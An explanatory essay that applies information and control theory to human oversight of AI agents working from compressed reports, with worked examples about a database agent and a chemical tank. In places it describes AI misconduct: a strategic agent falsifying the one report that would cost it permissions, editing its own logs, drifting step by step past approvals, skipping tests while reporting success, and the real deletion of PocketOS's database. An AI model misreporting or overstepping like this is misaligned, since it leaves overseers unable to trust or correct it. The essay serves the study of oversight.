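# Overseeing AI agents through compressed summaries of what they see

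## The agent, the overseer and the report between them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Both become harder when the system is an agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. Agents read far more than the people responsible for them can, so those people mostly work from summaries.

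Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its customer database for a day. The agent reads 200,000 words of logs, error messages and configuration files, restarts a stalled process, and deletes some tables to free disk space. In the evening, it sends the engineer on duty a 200-word report. The engineer has to decide from that report whether the agent may continue tomorrow.

The engineer is the overseer, meaning whoever must approve, correct or stop the agent while seeing less than it does. An automatic controller or another AI model can also be the overseer. An AI model that reviews another model's actions, reasoning or reports is called a monitor. The 200 words are the report. A report can also be a single number, an alarm, an excerpt or a log, as long as it reaches the overseer. A reporting rule turns what the agent observed into the report. The rule may be a written specification or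 just the agent's habit of mentioning what seems important. The raw record is the full log of what the agent saw and did.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives an agent four components: a goal, a memory, an interface through which it observes and acts, and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system runs. A program that follows a fixed script has no policy generator. An overseer can't inspect an agent's plan in advance, as they could a script, because the agent hasn't made the plan yet.

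The proportions in the example are plausible. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens (word fragments) as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the difference was input, and much of that was the same material fed to the model again at every round, so the figure overstates how much distinct information there was. Still, to keep up, an overseer would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them and its changes of plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this often exceeds what people can do. Foster points out that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds. Some narrowing of what overseers see is therefore unavoidable,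 and it matters most which assurances they keep when they see less.

### What a few bits can tell apart

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, measures information in bits. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and *n* such devices have 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, so a report of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>n</sup> situations. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of this measure. He treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and required the system to work for every possible selection because its designer does not know which one will occur. A reporting rule must likewise work when things go wrong as well as when they go normally.

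Say the company replaces the evening summary with an hourly status code of three bits. That allows eight codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 000 | Nothing unusual |
| 001 | Slow queries |
| 010 | Disk nearly full |
| 011 | Backup failed |
| 100 | Repeated failed logins |
| 101 | Tables changed |
| 110 | Tables deleted |
| 111 | Agent has stopped and needs a decision |

An engineer who receives the code 110 knows that the agent deleted something in the past hour, but not whether it was an expired log table or the table of customer orders. If the database has 1,024 tables, identifying one takes ten bits. Three bits could identify only eight tables, even if every code named a table.

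A less obvious loss occurs when several conditions hold in the same hour. The seven conditions below the first row can occur in any combination, so there are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible kinds of hour. The engineer most needs to hear about an hour in which a backup failed and the agent also deleted tables, but that combination has no code. The rule must rank the two events, and the report omits the lower-ranked one. The agent could spread a longer message over several hours (four codes are enough to name a table), but then the engineer would get the news late. For some physical systems, the data-rate theorem of control theory gives the number of bits per step that is enough to keep the system stable.

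The 200-word summary can hold far more information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word carries at most 15.6 bits, so the summary carries at most about 3,100 bits, compared with about 3.1 million for the raw record. Real English carries less, because letters and words follow statistical patterns. Almost any single fact would still fit, since "deleted the orders table" takes only four words. Choosing what to include is therefore a bigger difficulty for the engineer than the summary's length.

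### The data processing inequality

Could a clever enough reader make up for a poor report? Information theory has a definite answer. Let X be what happened in the database, Y the report, and Z anything that someone later makes out of the report alone: a translation, a risk score, a monitor's verdict. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words: nothing done to a report recovers what the report left out.

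Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of university course notes, proves this in a few lines. One can split the information that Y and Z jointly give about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The bar means "given that one already knows". The last term is zero because Z comes from Y alone and adds no information about X once Y is known. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so dropping both terms leaves the inequality. A monitor that reads only the evening summary may notice that a sentence sounds evasive, but it can infer only what the wording already contains.

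Under the inequality, a summary can still keep all the information relevant to a question. In Xie's example, someone estimating the bias of a bent coin from a series of tosses needs only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Likewise, a single yes or no is enough to report whether any backup failed today. But such a report is complete only for the one question that somebody chose beforehand.

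*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that processing leaves less information "in the absence of additional information sources". An engineer has an additional source if she queries the database herself or spot-checks a sample of reports against the raw record. The data processing inequality does not apply to what she learns that way.

It also doesn't follow that she should read all 200,000 words. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from it as from the plain text, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from it, so decryption creates information that the human can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces the discrepancy to Shannon's measure, which assumes observers with unlimited computing power. A good summary can therefore help a tired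 engineer a great deal even though it adds no information, in Shannon's sense, to the log.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applies the inequality to AI agents, which produce both a text and a log of the software tools they called. Shin proves that someone who reads only the text cannot recover the part of the agent's behaviour that the text leaves undetermined, and concludes that the gap between what an agent says and what it does is undetectable from text. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because if false reports tend to read differently from true ones, a reader can do better than chance at telling them apart. Only a gap that leaves no trace in the wording is undetectable from the text.

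### Four guarantees

A guarantee is a statement about outcomes that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. When people call oversight "safe" or "reliable", they conflate at least four different guarantees.

One guarantee is that the system stays within safe limits. Foster calls the set of permitted states a safety envelope, and an agent satisfies it if no policy the agent might generate can lead to a state outside it. Checking every such policy may be intractable, so Foster proposes enforcing the limit outside the agent, in a small trusted mechanism such as a permission system that blocks the deletion of a table until a copy exists elsewhere. If that mechanism covers every route to deletion, the guarantee holds even when the engineer reads no report.

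Detecting violations protects less than preventing them when the damage is permanent. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, since auditing logs is useless if the auditor cannot work out from them what went wrong. As a rough measure, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the company's checks cover 90 percent of the agent's actions, catch 80 percent of the violations among those, and lead to a repair for half of those caught, they correct 36 percent of all violations.

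A guarantee that the agent gains nothing by misreporting concerns incentives. It means that, whatever the agent has seen, no false report would serve its objective better than the true one. The agent may still do serious damage, such as deleting the orders table by mistake, and report it promptly and accurately. An agent locked inside a safety envelope, on the other hand, may lie freely without damaging the tables.

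The guarantee that training rewards the right behaviour applies earlier, while developers are still shaping what the agent pursues. If two agents write the same 200-word report, but one tested every backup and the other tested none, a grader who sees only the report must give both the same score. Shin states this as a theorem about rewards that depend on text alone, and calls the resulting gap between promise and conduct inevitable. But the argument shows only that both agents get the same reward. The conclusion that training will favour the worse agent needs a further premise, and Shin offers a plausible one, that the shortcut earns the same reward with fewer actions.

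### Oversight after the fact and control in time

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, experienced something close to the engineer's worst case. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its volume-level backups with a single command to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and records a 30-hour outage.

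An hourly code would not have helped, and even a complete and honest report sent at the moment of deletion would not have helped much. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which operates before or during an action to prevent failure, from oversight, which either works at the level of policy or comes after the action, when it can detect, repair or discourage failure. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include real-time intervention. Control by a person fails whenever harm occurs before the person can understand the situation and react.

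After-the-fact review is still useful when someone can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood's example is a bank that discovers a fraud late and reverses the payment. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that real-time mechanisms are necessary, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a prompt that comes after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

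But good timing does not make up for poor content. The same work notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control when shown the wrong evidence.

### Who reports, and by what rule

How far the engineer can rely on a code of 000 depends on what produced it. A reporter that follows an agreed rule, as a thermometer or a logging script does, sends 000 exactly when the conditions for 000 hold. Its reports are coarse, but the engineer knows how coarse, and can even learn something from what is missing. A careless reporter makes errors without regard to their effect, such as skipping a file, misreading a log, or filling a gap with a plausible sentence. A strategic reporter chooses its reports for their effect on the overseer's decision,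 so its errors are concentrated in cases where the overseer would otherwise have stepped in. Researchers have documented false reports by real agents, but a false statement alone is not enough to tell whether the agent was careless or strategic.

A spot check can be much more likely to catch a careless agent than a strategic one. Suppose the engineer picks 24 of a month's 720 hourly codes at random and compares them with the raw record. If a careless agent gets one code in twenty wrong, she has about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one error. If a strategic agent falsifies only the code for the one hour that would have made it lose its permissions, her chance of finding it is one in thirty.

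What a report guarantees therefore depends on who sets the reporting rule, who carries it out, and whether the overseer can check the raw record. One party may set the rule and another carry it out. For example, the company may write "report every deletion" into its instructions and leave the agent to judge whether emptying a table counts as one. The company can set the rule for the hourly code and have a logging program carry it out, but the agent usually does both for the evening summary. This fits the complaint of Mitchell and colleagues that current systems reveal their own processing on their own terms.

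The raw record is then the engineer's only independent check on the agent. That check works only if the record is complete, she has the time and skill to read the part that matters, and something other than the agent writes it. Shin relies on this last condition in treating tool-call logs as evidence, since the software that dispatches each call records it, whatever the agent later writes about it. An agent with permission to edit the log could remove that independence.

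## Keeping a system within safe limits on a few bits per step

Whether an hourly code of three bits is enough depends on how quickly trouble grows between one report and the next. Control theory answers this exactly for systems simple enough to write down. Take a chemical tank whose temperature runs away from its target unless someone corrects it, and let x be the deviation in degrees. From one minute to the next,

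next x = a·x + correction + disturbance

where the growth factor a is greater than 1 and the disturbance never exceeds W in either direction. With a = 2, a tank that is one degree too warm will be two degrees too warm a minute later if nobody acts, and four degrees a minute after that. A sensor measures x exactly but can send only one of N labels per minute. The overseer is the controller, which receives the label and chooses the correction.

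### Counting ranges

Suppose the controller knows that x lies between −L and L. The sensor divides this interval into N equal ranges and sends the label of the range that contains x. Replacing an exact value by the label of its range is called quantization. The controller now knows x to within L/N on either side of the range's midpoint, and it picks the correction that cancels a times the midpoint. What remains is a times the error, at most aL/N, plus a new disturbance of at most W. If this remainder is no larger than L, the tank stays between −L and L forever. The smallest such L satisfies

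L = aL/N + W, or L = W/(1 − a/N)

Let a = 2 and W = 1. Four labels then keep the tank within 2 degrees of its target, and three keep it within 3. With two labels the equation becomes L = L + 1, which has no solution, because each report halves the uncertainty, the tank's dynamics double it again, and the disturbance adds another degree every minute.

Two labels are enough for a slower tank. If a is 1.5, they keep its temperature within 4 degrees. Kostina, Peres and colleagues derive this two-label bound in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) and note that no scheme can improve on it.

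### The data-rate theorem

N labels carry log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so the condition N > a means the data rate, in bits per step, must exceed log<sub>2</sub> a. This is the data-rate theorem for a single variable.

The counting above shows that such a rate is enough. It is also necessary, even without disturbances. After n steps, an initial interval of width 1 has stretched to width a<sup>n</sup>. The controller has received one of at most N<sup>n</sup> sequences of labels, so it has at most N<sup>n</sup> sequences of corrections to choose from, and each only shifts the stretched interval. If N is smaller than a, the share of starting points that these shifts can bring back into any fixed range is proportional to (N/a)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero. This holds for any coding scheme, because the argument doesn't depend on how the sensor chooses its labels.

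The rate is an average, so it does not have to correspond to a whole number of labels. If the sensor of the doubling tank can send one of two labels in one minute and one of three in the next, the limit alternates between 5 and 6 degrees and does not grow further. That takes an average of 1.29 bits per minute, compared with the theorem's minimum of just over 1.

When several quantities grow at once, their bit requirements add up. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (Kawan and Delvenne, 2014) gives the minimum as the sum of log<sub>2</sub>|λ| over the unstable modes, which are the independent directions in which the system grows, each by its own factor λ. A plant with factors 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs 1 + 0.585 bits; the third mode dies out by itself and needs none. Kostina and colleagues show that the sensor can serve all the modes over one channel by handling them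 in turn. A sensor that watches twenty independent doubling tanks must still send more than 20 bits a minute.

Kawan and Delvenne trace this line of work to Delchamps. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits more general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter and to Hespanha and colleagues. It credits the versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

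Real disturbances may have no maximum size. Nair and Evans proved that a fixed set of ranges then fails at any data rate, because a disturbance eventually pushes the state so far beyond the outermost range that the correction cannot bring it back. Letting the ranges change size solves this. In the scheme of Kostina and colleagues, which needs only one bit per step when a is below 2, the sensor normally reports whether x is positive or negative. At agreed times it instead reports whether x is still within the expected limits. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting, and both sides widen the limits by a large factor each step until x is inside them again. The controller therefore needs both the history and the schedule to interpret each bit.

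The guarantee is weaker than before. It bounds an average of the deviation's size over all possible noise, but the tank will occasionally be far outside any chosen limit. Guaranteeing that the tank never leaves the safe range is possible only if the disturbances have a maximum size.

### Late and lost reports

A report that arrives one minute late tells the controller where the tank was. By the time the correction takes effect, the uncertainty has doubled once more and another disturbance has arrived, so the four-label limit of 2 degrees becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. A second minute of delay makes it 2·5 + 1 = 11. The following limits, in degrees, hold for a = 2 and W = 1:

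| Labels per step | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3 | 7 |

More bandwidth cannot make up for delay. Three labels on time are as good as a perfect reading one minute late, and at a delay of two minutes no amount of detail brings the limit below 7. *AI Harness* (2026), a study of the software that vets an AI agent's proposed actions, describes a similar limitation: if something goes wrong after the software has acted, and nothing in its data predicted it, no amount of information about the earlier state makes it possible to tailor a response to that event.

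The effect of delay on the required rate depends on the goal. Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay leaves the minimum number of labels for stability unchanged. Stability requires only that some limit exist, and the table has a finite limit in every row from three labels up. Kawan and Delvenne, whose goal is to stay within a given limit, warn that their minimum rates are no longer tight once there is a delay. If the tank must stay within 4 degrees, three labels are enough without delay, six are necessary with a delay of one minute, and the task is impossible with a delay of two minutes.

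Lost reports do a different kind of damage. Suppose that every report gives the exact temperature but that each one goes missing with probability p, independently of the others. When a report arrives, the controller's error is only the latest disturbance. When one is lost, the old error doubles, so its square quadruples. If σ² is the mean squared disturbance and V the mean squared error, then in the long run

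V = 4pV + σ², or V = σ²/(1 − 4p)

Losing 10 percent of reports raises V to 1.7 times σ², losing 20 percent raises it to 5 times, and losing 24 percent raises it to 25 times. At 25 percent, V has no finite value. For a general growth factor a, this threshold is 1/a². *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) sets out the problem for systems with many variables, where the threshold is harder to find. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) proves that slightly irregular sampling times bring the threshold back to 1/a², where a is now the largest growth factor. With only four labels, even a report that arrives leaves some error behind, and the threshold for the doubling tank falls to 20 percent. This follows from a necessary condition that *Random-Time, State-Dependent Stochastic Drift for Markov Chains* (2010) attributes to Minero and colleagues.

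Even below the threshold, the error has no hard limit. Ten reports in a row will eventually go missing, and by then the error can reach 2,047 degrees. Regularly spaced gaps do much less harm. Under a formula from Kostina and colleagues, three labels keep the doubling tank within a fixed limit as long as just over 63 percent of minutes carry a report and the empty minutes are evenly spaced.

The tolerable loss also depends on what one wants to guarantee. Average capacity is what matters if there are no disturbances and the error only has to die away with probability one. The necessary condition in *Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (2018), a paper mainly about the information carried by message timing, would allow half of all two-bit reports to go missing. For stricter goals over noisy channels, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*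 replaces Shannon's capacity with "anytime capacity", which also accounts for how quickly the receiver's errors about past messages die out. A channel's average bit rate is therefore of little use for judging safety until someone specifies how bad the worst moments may be.

### The data rate of a safe set

Foster's safety envelope is a set of states that the system must never leave. In control theory, the invariance entropy of such a set is the smallest average number of bits per step that allows a controller to keep the system inside it. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) explains this by counting corrections, since a report of n bits can lead to at most 2<sup>n</sup> different ones. Let r(τ) be the smallest number of correction sequences such that, wherever in the set the system starts, at least one of them keeps it inside for τ steps. The invariance entropy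 is the limit of log<sub>2</sub> r(τ)/τ as τ grows. For the doubling tank without disturbances, r(τ) grows like 2<sup>τ</sup>, so the invariance entropy is one bit per step, which agrees with the data-rate theorem.

When there are disturbances, no sequence fixed in advance will work, because the right correction depends on what the disturbance has just done. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, therefore count how many labels the controller must be ready to receive next at each step. They prove that the resulting entropy equals the minimum rate. For a system like the tank, they also calculate that a memoryless scheme, in which each label depends only on the current state, needs aL/(L − W) labels, rounded up. This is the earlier equation solved for N.

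Their formula shows why a safe set is a better goal than stability. In one of their examples a is 1/2, so deviations halve on their own and the data-rate theorem requires no bits. A designer who checked only for stability would therefore install no sensor. But disturbances can reach 3, so without control the state stays bounded but can drift to almost 6, outside the safe set of −4 to 4. The formula gives two labels, so the controller needs one bit per step to learn which side of the target the state is on.

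The sum of logs can also overestimate the rate needed. Kawan studies chaotic systems, in which nearby states separate quickly, so the sum can be large. But if the motion stays inside the safe set on its own, it needs no control. Kawan proves that the rate must be at least the total instability minus the part that does not lead out of the set, and shows that this bound is exact in two extreme cases.

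Another example from Rungger and Zamani is closer to software because it has no growth factor. A system moves between two safe states. In the first, only action A is safe, and in the second, only action B. After either action, the system may land in either state. The controller can't predict the next state from past ones, so it needs one full bit at every step. Calculating the entropy is harder for larger systems. Tomar, Kawan and Zamani (2020) compute rigorous upper bounds in *Numerical over-approximation of invariance entropy via finite abstractions*, but they cannot yet tell how far these are above the true value.

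### From the tank to the database agent

The derivation relied on the tank's growth factor, a number that measures its state, a maximum disturbance and a sensor that reports by the agreed rule. None of these is automatically available for an AI agent.

Even in the tank, uncertainty about growth weakens the guarantee. If the growth factor a can take any value between 1.5 and 2.5 each minute, four equal ranges guarantee a bound of 8 degrees instead of 2, and even a perfect reading guarantees only 2 instead of 1. Control theorists have relaxed the assumption that growth is known exactly. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) treats systems whose parameters the designer knows only approximately, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a scheme that works with finitely many bits even though growth is unpredictable.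 But both papers start from an equation with an uncertain number in it, and it is hard to say what equation would describe a misunderstanding about a customer database.

The state is hard to measure too. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose several readings for a working agent, including the number of rule violations it attempts, how fast it uses up its budget, and the distance between its current plan and its instructions after a language model turns both into lists of numbers. A company can record all of these, but keeping them within limits keeps the orders table safe only to the extent that they track what happens to it.

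The third assumption fails most seriously. In the formula aL/(L − W), the number of labels grows without limit as the largest disturbance W approaches the half-width L of the safe set. Once a single step can cross the whole set, no data rate is enough. The command that deleted the PocketOS database was such a step. More frequent or more detailed reports cannot restore the guarantee, but a permission system that stops the agent from deleting tables can, because it reduces W.

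Every step of the derivation assumes that x is in the range given by the sensor's label, so the argument fails at the first step if the sensor reports strategically.

### What "oversight capacity" means in recent work

Researchers have only begun to apply the theorem to language models. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) connects it to what an agent keeps in memory, and its survey of work on model memory and context compression found no earlier examples of this connection. Several other recent papers assign a "capacity" to AI oversight in different ways, using a mix of proofs and analogies.

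Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an agent's work as a noisy channel. Each item comes out wrong with probability ε<sub>0</sub> if nobody reviews it and with a smaller probability ε<sub>1</sub> if somebody does, and the budget allows review of a share B of the items. If H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, the capacity is

C = (1 − B)(1 − H(ε<sub>0</sub>)) + B(1 − H(ε<sub>1</sub>))

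Suppose an agent gets 20 percent of items wrong and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in the items they check, so that 6 percent of reviewed items stay wrong. The capacity is then 0.28 bits per item with no review, 0.38 if reviewers check a quarter of the items, and 0.67 if they check all of them. Azevedo proves the capacity theorem for reviewers who pick items at random, regardless of earlier results, and log which items they picked. The proof doesn't cover reviewers who look harder after finding a mistake, as sensible reviewers would.

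The capacity figure may also be of limited use here. Channels reach their capacity by spreading each message redundantly over many uses and decoding them together, which a company that has an agent close support tickets does not do. The company wants to know what share of tickets are handled correctly, which in this example is 83.5 percent by simple multiplication.

Azevedo labels the other two laws as approximations. Under one, quality falls roughly in proportion to the unpredictability of the workflow. The other estimates how long a system can run unattended by dividing its margin of quality by its rate of decline. Azevedo says the paper's table of parallels with Shannon's theory shows a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence. The most useful result doesn't depend on channel theory. If an agent is right 67 percent of the time and reviewers who check everything catch 70 percent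 of its errors, the finished work is right 90 percent of the time, so a manager who sees only the finished work will trust the agent too much.

Two papers apply capacity to human feedback during training. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats the human evaluator as a channel and derives lower and upper bounds on the remaining error from the same capacity term. Under its assumptions, more examples alone cannot push the error below the lower bound. The paper describes reports of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter, only as consistent with the theory. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) predicts that the number of human comparisons needed grows linearly with the gap in capacity between person and AI. It calls this a structural prediction because the quantities needed to calculate the actual number are unknown.

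A second family of arguments starts from the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s: a regulator can hold a variable steady only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it must counter. Telukunta and colleagues conclude from it that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically". Their inequality is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's behaviour and H(O) that of the oversight. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, and mutual information can never exceed H(O). The inequality therefore holds for any two variables whatever. An overseer who ignores the agent and tosses a coin satisfies it, so it cannot show that any overseer falls short. A second inequality, under which human variety times an amplification factor must at least equal the agents' variety, would impose a real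 limit, but the authors neither derive it nor say in what units to measure variety. It is an analogy.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) presents a stronger version as a theorem: the entropy of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the capacity of the regulator's channel. This bound holds if, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Software often violates that condition. For example, a permission check that refuses every deletion produces the same harmless outcome for a thousand different bad commands without having to tell them apart. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more careful. It uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-time audit cannot oversee a fleet of agents, but calls its argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

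*AI Harness* proves its version of the bound, which correctly depends on how many situations call for incompatible responses, not on how many behaviours the agent has. If every kind of misconduct calls for the same response, stopping the agent, one bit is enough. If there are eight equally likely situations, no two of which share a safe response, an overseer who may choose wrongly one time in a hundred needs about 2.9 bits. This figure comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to error rates. Counting conflicts only between pairs of situations can miss conflicts among larger groups. Suppose that actions 1 and 2 are safe in one situation, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third. Any two of these situations share a safe action, but no action is safe in all three. The paper also states that its bound does not hold unconditionally for arbitrary agents. Someone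 must first list the situations and the safe responses to each, which is easier for a database with fixed permissions than for an agent with a web browser.

None of these counts measures whether the overseer will use the responses available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation, and argues that Ashby's law concerns the latter. An engineer who has a stop button but is asleep contributes nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a milder case, a reviewer who tires as more of an agent's actions come up for approval. In its simulations, safety peaks when only some of the actions go to the reviewer, and declines as more are sent. The simulations use real scored data but no human subjects, so they cannot show where the peak would be for an actual engineer. Unlike the simulated reviewer, the tank's controller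 never does worse for receiving an extra label.

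## Reports sent only when something changes

The tank's sensor sends a label every minute, even if nothing has happened. An engineer would rather get reports from an agent only when something has happened. In event-triggered control, the sensor measures all the time but sends a report only when a set condition, called the trigger, holds.

In the doubling tank, with disturbances of at most 1 degree, the controller estimates the temperature between reports from the last report and its own corrections. The sensor runs the same calculation, as in *Event-based State Estimation* (2017), so it has the controller's estimate without the controller having to send it. Every minute, the sensor compares that estimate with the actual temperature. If they differ by more than 1 degree, it sends the temperature, and the gap drops to zero. Otherwise it sends nothing.

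When every disturbance is 0.1 degrees in the same direction, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and then 1.5 degrees, so the sensor reports every fourth minute. With disturbances of 1 degree, it reports every second minute. In both cases the tank stays within 3 degrees of its target, compared with 1 degree if the sensor sent an exact reading every minute.

When a controller receives no report, it can infer that the gap is at most 1 degree. With no sensor at all, its estimate could be off by 7 degrees after three minutes. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) calls the information gained from silence "negative information", though its own estimator ignores it for simplicity. *Exploration into Optimal State Estimation with Event-triggered Communication* (2023) proves that using a whole run of silent steps never gives a larger expected squared error than using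 only the latest one. The controller can make inferences from silence only if it has the trigger rule and every report arrives.

### Timing in place of bits

This scheme sends fewer messages, but each one contains an exact temperature. According to *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (Tallapragada and Cortés, 2014), most research on event triggers did the same. If the sensor watches continuously and reports at the instant the gap reaches 1 degree, the report's arrival already gives the controller the size of the gap, so the report needs only one bit, for the direction.

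Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, worked out how much this timing is worth. Their system follows

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, u the correction and A the rate of growth. There are no disturbances, and the sensor measures x exactly. Each report arrives intact, but after an unknown delay of up to γ. The sensor reports when the gap reaches a threshold that shrinks at the rate σ, so the gap must die away over time. Each report must cut the gap to at most a fraction ρ<sub>0</sub> of the threshold.

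With no delay, a single bit settles the matter for good, since the controller then knows the state exactly and nothing disturbs it. With a delay, the arrival of a report shows only that the gap reached the threshold at some moment in the past γ seconds. The gap has grown since then by an unknown amount. If this uncertainty is too large, the sensor must spend bits on telling the controller when it sent the report. For this trigger, the minimum transmission rate in the worst case is approximately

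R = (A + σ)/ln 2 · max{0, 1 + log<sub>2</sub>(e<sup>Aγ</sup> − 1) / log<sub>2</sub>(e<sup>σγ</sup>/ρ<sub>0</sub>)}

The first factor is the classic limit from the data-rate theorem, adjusted for how fast the gap must shrink. For a tank that doubles its deviation every minute, with a threshold that halves every minute and ρ<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, the classic limit is 2 bits a minute. The formula gives these minimum rates:

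| Longest possible delay | Bits per minute |
|---|---|
| Up to 7.6 seconds | any positive rate |
| 15 seconds | 0.7 |
| 30 seconds | 1.3 |
| 1 minute | 2.0 |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 |
| 5 minutes | 3.2 |

The critical delay is 7.6 seconds. With a delay of 5 seconds, each report needs only the bit for the direction, and the sensor sends at most 0.6 reports a minute. With a delay of one minute, the time in which the tank doubles its deviation, the information carried by the timing of the reports exactly offsets the effect of the delay. At longer delays, the required rate exceeds the classic limit and approaches 4 bits a minute.

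All of this is consistent with the data-rate theorem. The controller still needs 2 bits of information a minute, but gets some of them from the clock. The formula is also only a lower bound. The coding scheme that Khojasteh and colleagues construct needs about 3.2 bits a minute at a delay of one minute.

Disturbances weaken the guarantee. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed threshold and shows only that the state stays bounded. The rate its scheme needs is again near zero for short delays and above the classic limit for long ones, but the threshold must grow with the delay. If disturbances can add 1 degree in a minute and each report must cut the gap to a tenth of the threshold, the threshold has to exceed 0.6 degrees at a delay of 5 seconds and 10 degrees at a delay of one minute.

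The scheme also works on a physical system. Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, balanced an 18-centimetre plywood pendulum upright with two small propellers. The sensor read the angle every 3 milliseconds, and the experimenters added random delays to its reports. The classic limit for this pendulum is 10.56 bits per second. With delays of up to 6 milliseconds, the sensor sent one-bit packets at 8.66 bits per second, 18 percent below the limit. At 15 milliseconds, each packet needed 7 bits. Most runs succeeded, though disturbances occasionally exceeded the maximum the design assumes.

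### Drift below the threshold

A trigger compares the current value with a reference value, and a poor choice of reference can make the trigger useless. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.9 at every step and the threshold is 1. A trigger that measures change since the previous step never fires, so after a hundred steps the quantity has risen by 90 and the overseer has received no report.

If the trigger instead measures the distance from the last report, it fires at every second step. The overseer receives fifty reports, and the last reported value is never off by more than 1. Engineers call this rule send-on-delta. *Microgrid Optimal State Estimation Over IoT Wireless Sensor Networks With Event-Based Measurements* (2019) uses the fact that, between reports, the signal lies within the threshold of the last value sent. A variant in *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic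 Event Triggers* (2025) compares the current value with a prediction made from the last report. If a disk fills at a steady 0.9 gigabytes an hour and the first report includes that rate, no second report is necessary until the rate changes.

An AI agent can drift in the same way. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion of expired logs. The agent then deletes old backups, then tables nobody has opened for a year, then tables that merely look unused. Each step resembles the one before, so an agent that asks for approval only when its plan changes sharply will not ask. To catch the drift, it has to compare its current plan with the last one the engineer approved. This comparison is still rougher than the one for the tank, because nobody can run a copy of the engineer's beliefs.

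The size of the threshold matters too. *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026) describes a send-on-delta sensor whose threshold is about as large as the noise in its readings. Nearly every reading triggers a report, and each report resets the reference to a noisy value, so the reference wanders. If the threshold is high, an error below it can last indefinitely without triggering a report. Triggers that add up the error over time catch such errors, but *Efficiency of Event-Based Sampling According to Error Energy Criterion* notes that one such design is sensitive to noise.

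A fixed threshold also works poorly when the number of reports is capped. Rabi, Moustakides and Baras (2009), in *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation*, studied a randomly wandering quantity with a hard cap on reports in a given period. They found that send-on-delta performed poorly and advised against it in such cases. An engineer who accepts five interruptions a day sets such a cap, so the agent should adjust its threshold for asking as the remaining interruptions and hours change.

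### When the agent runs the trigger

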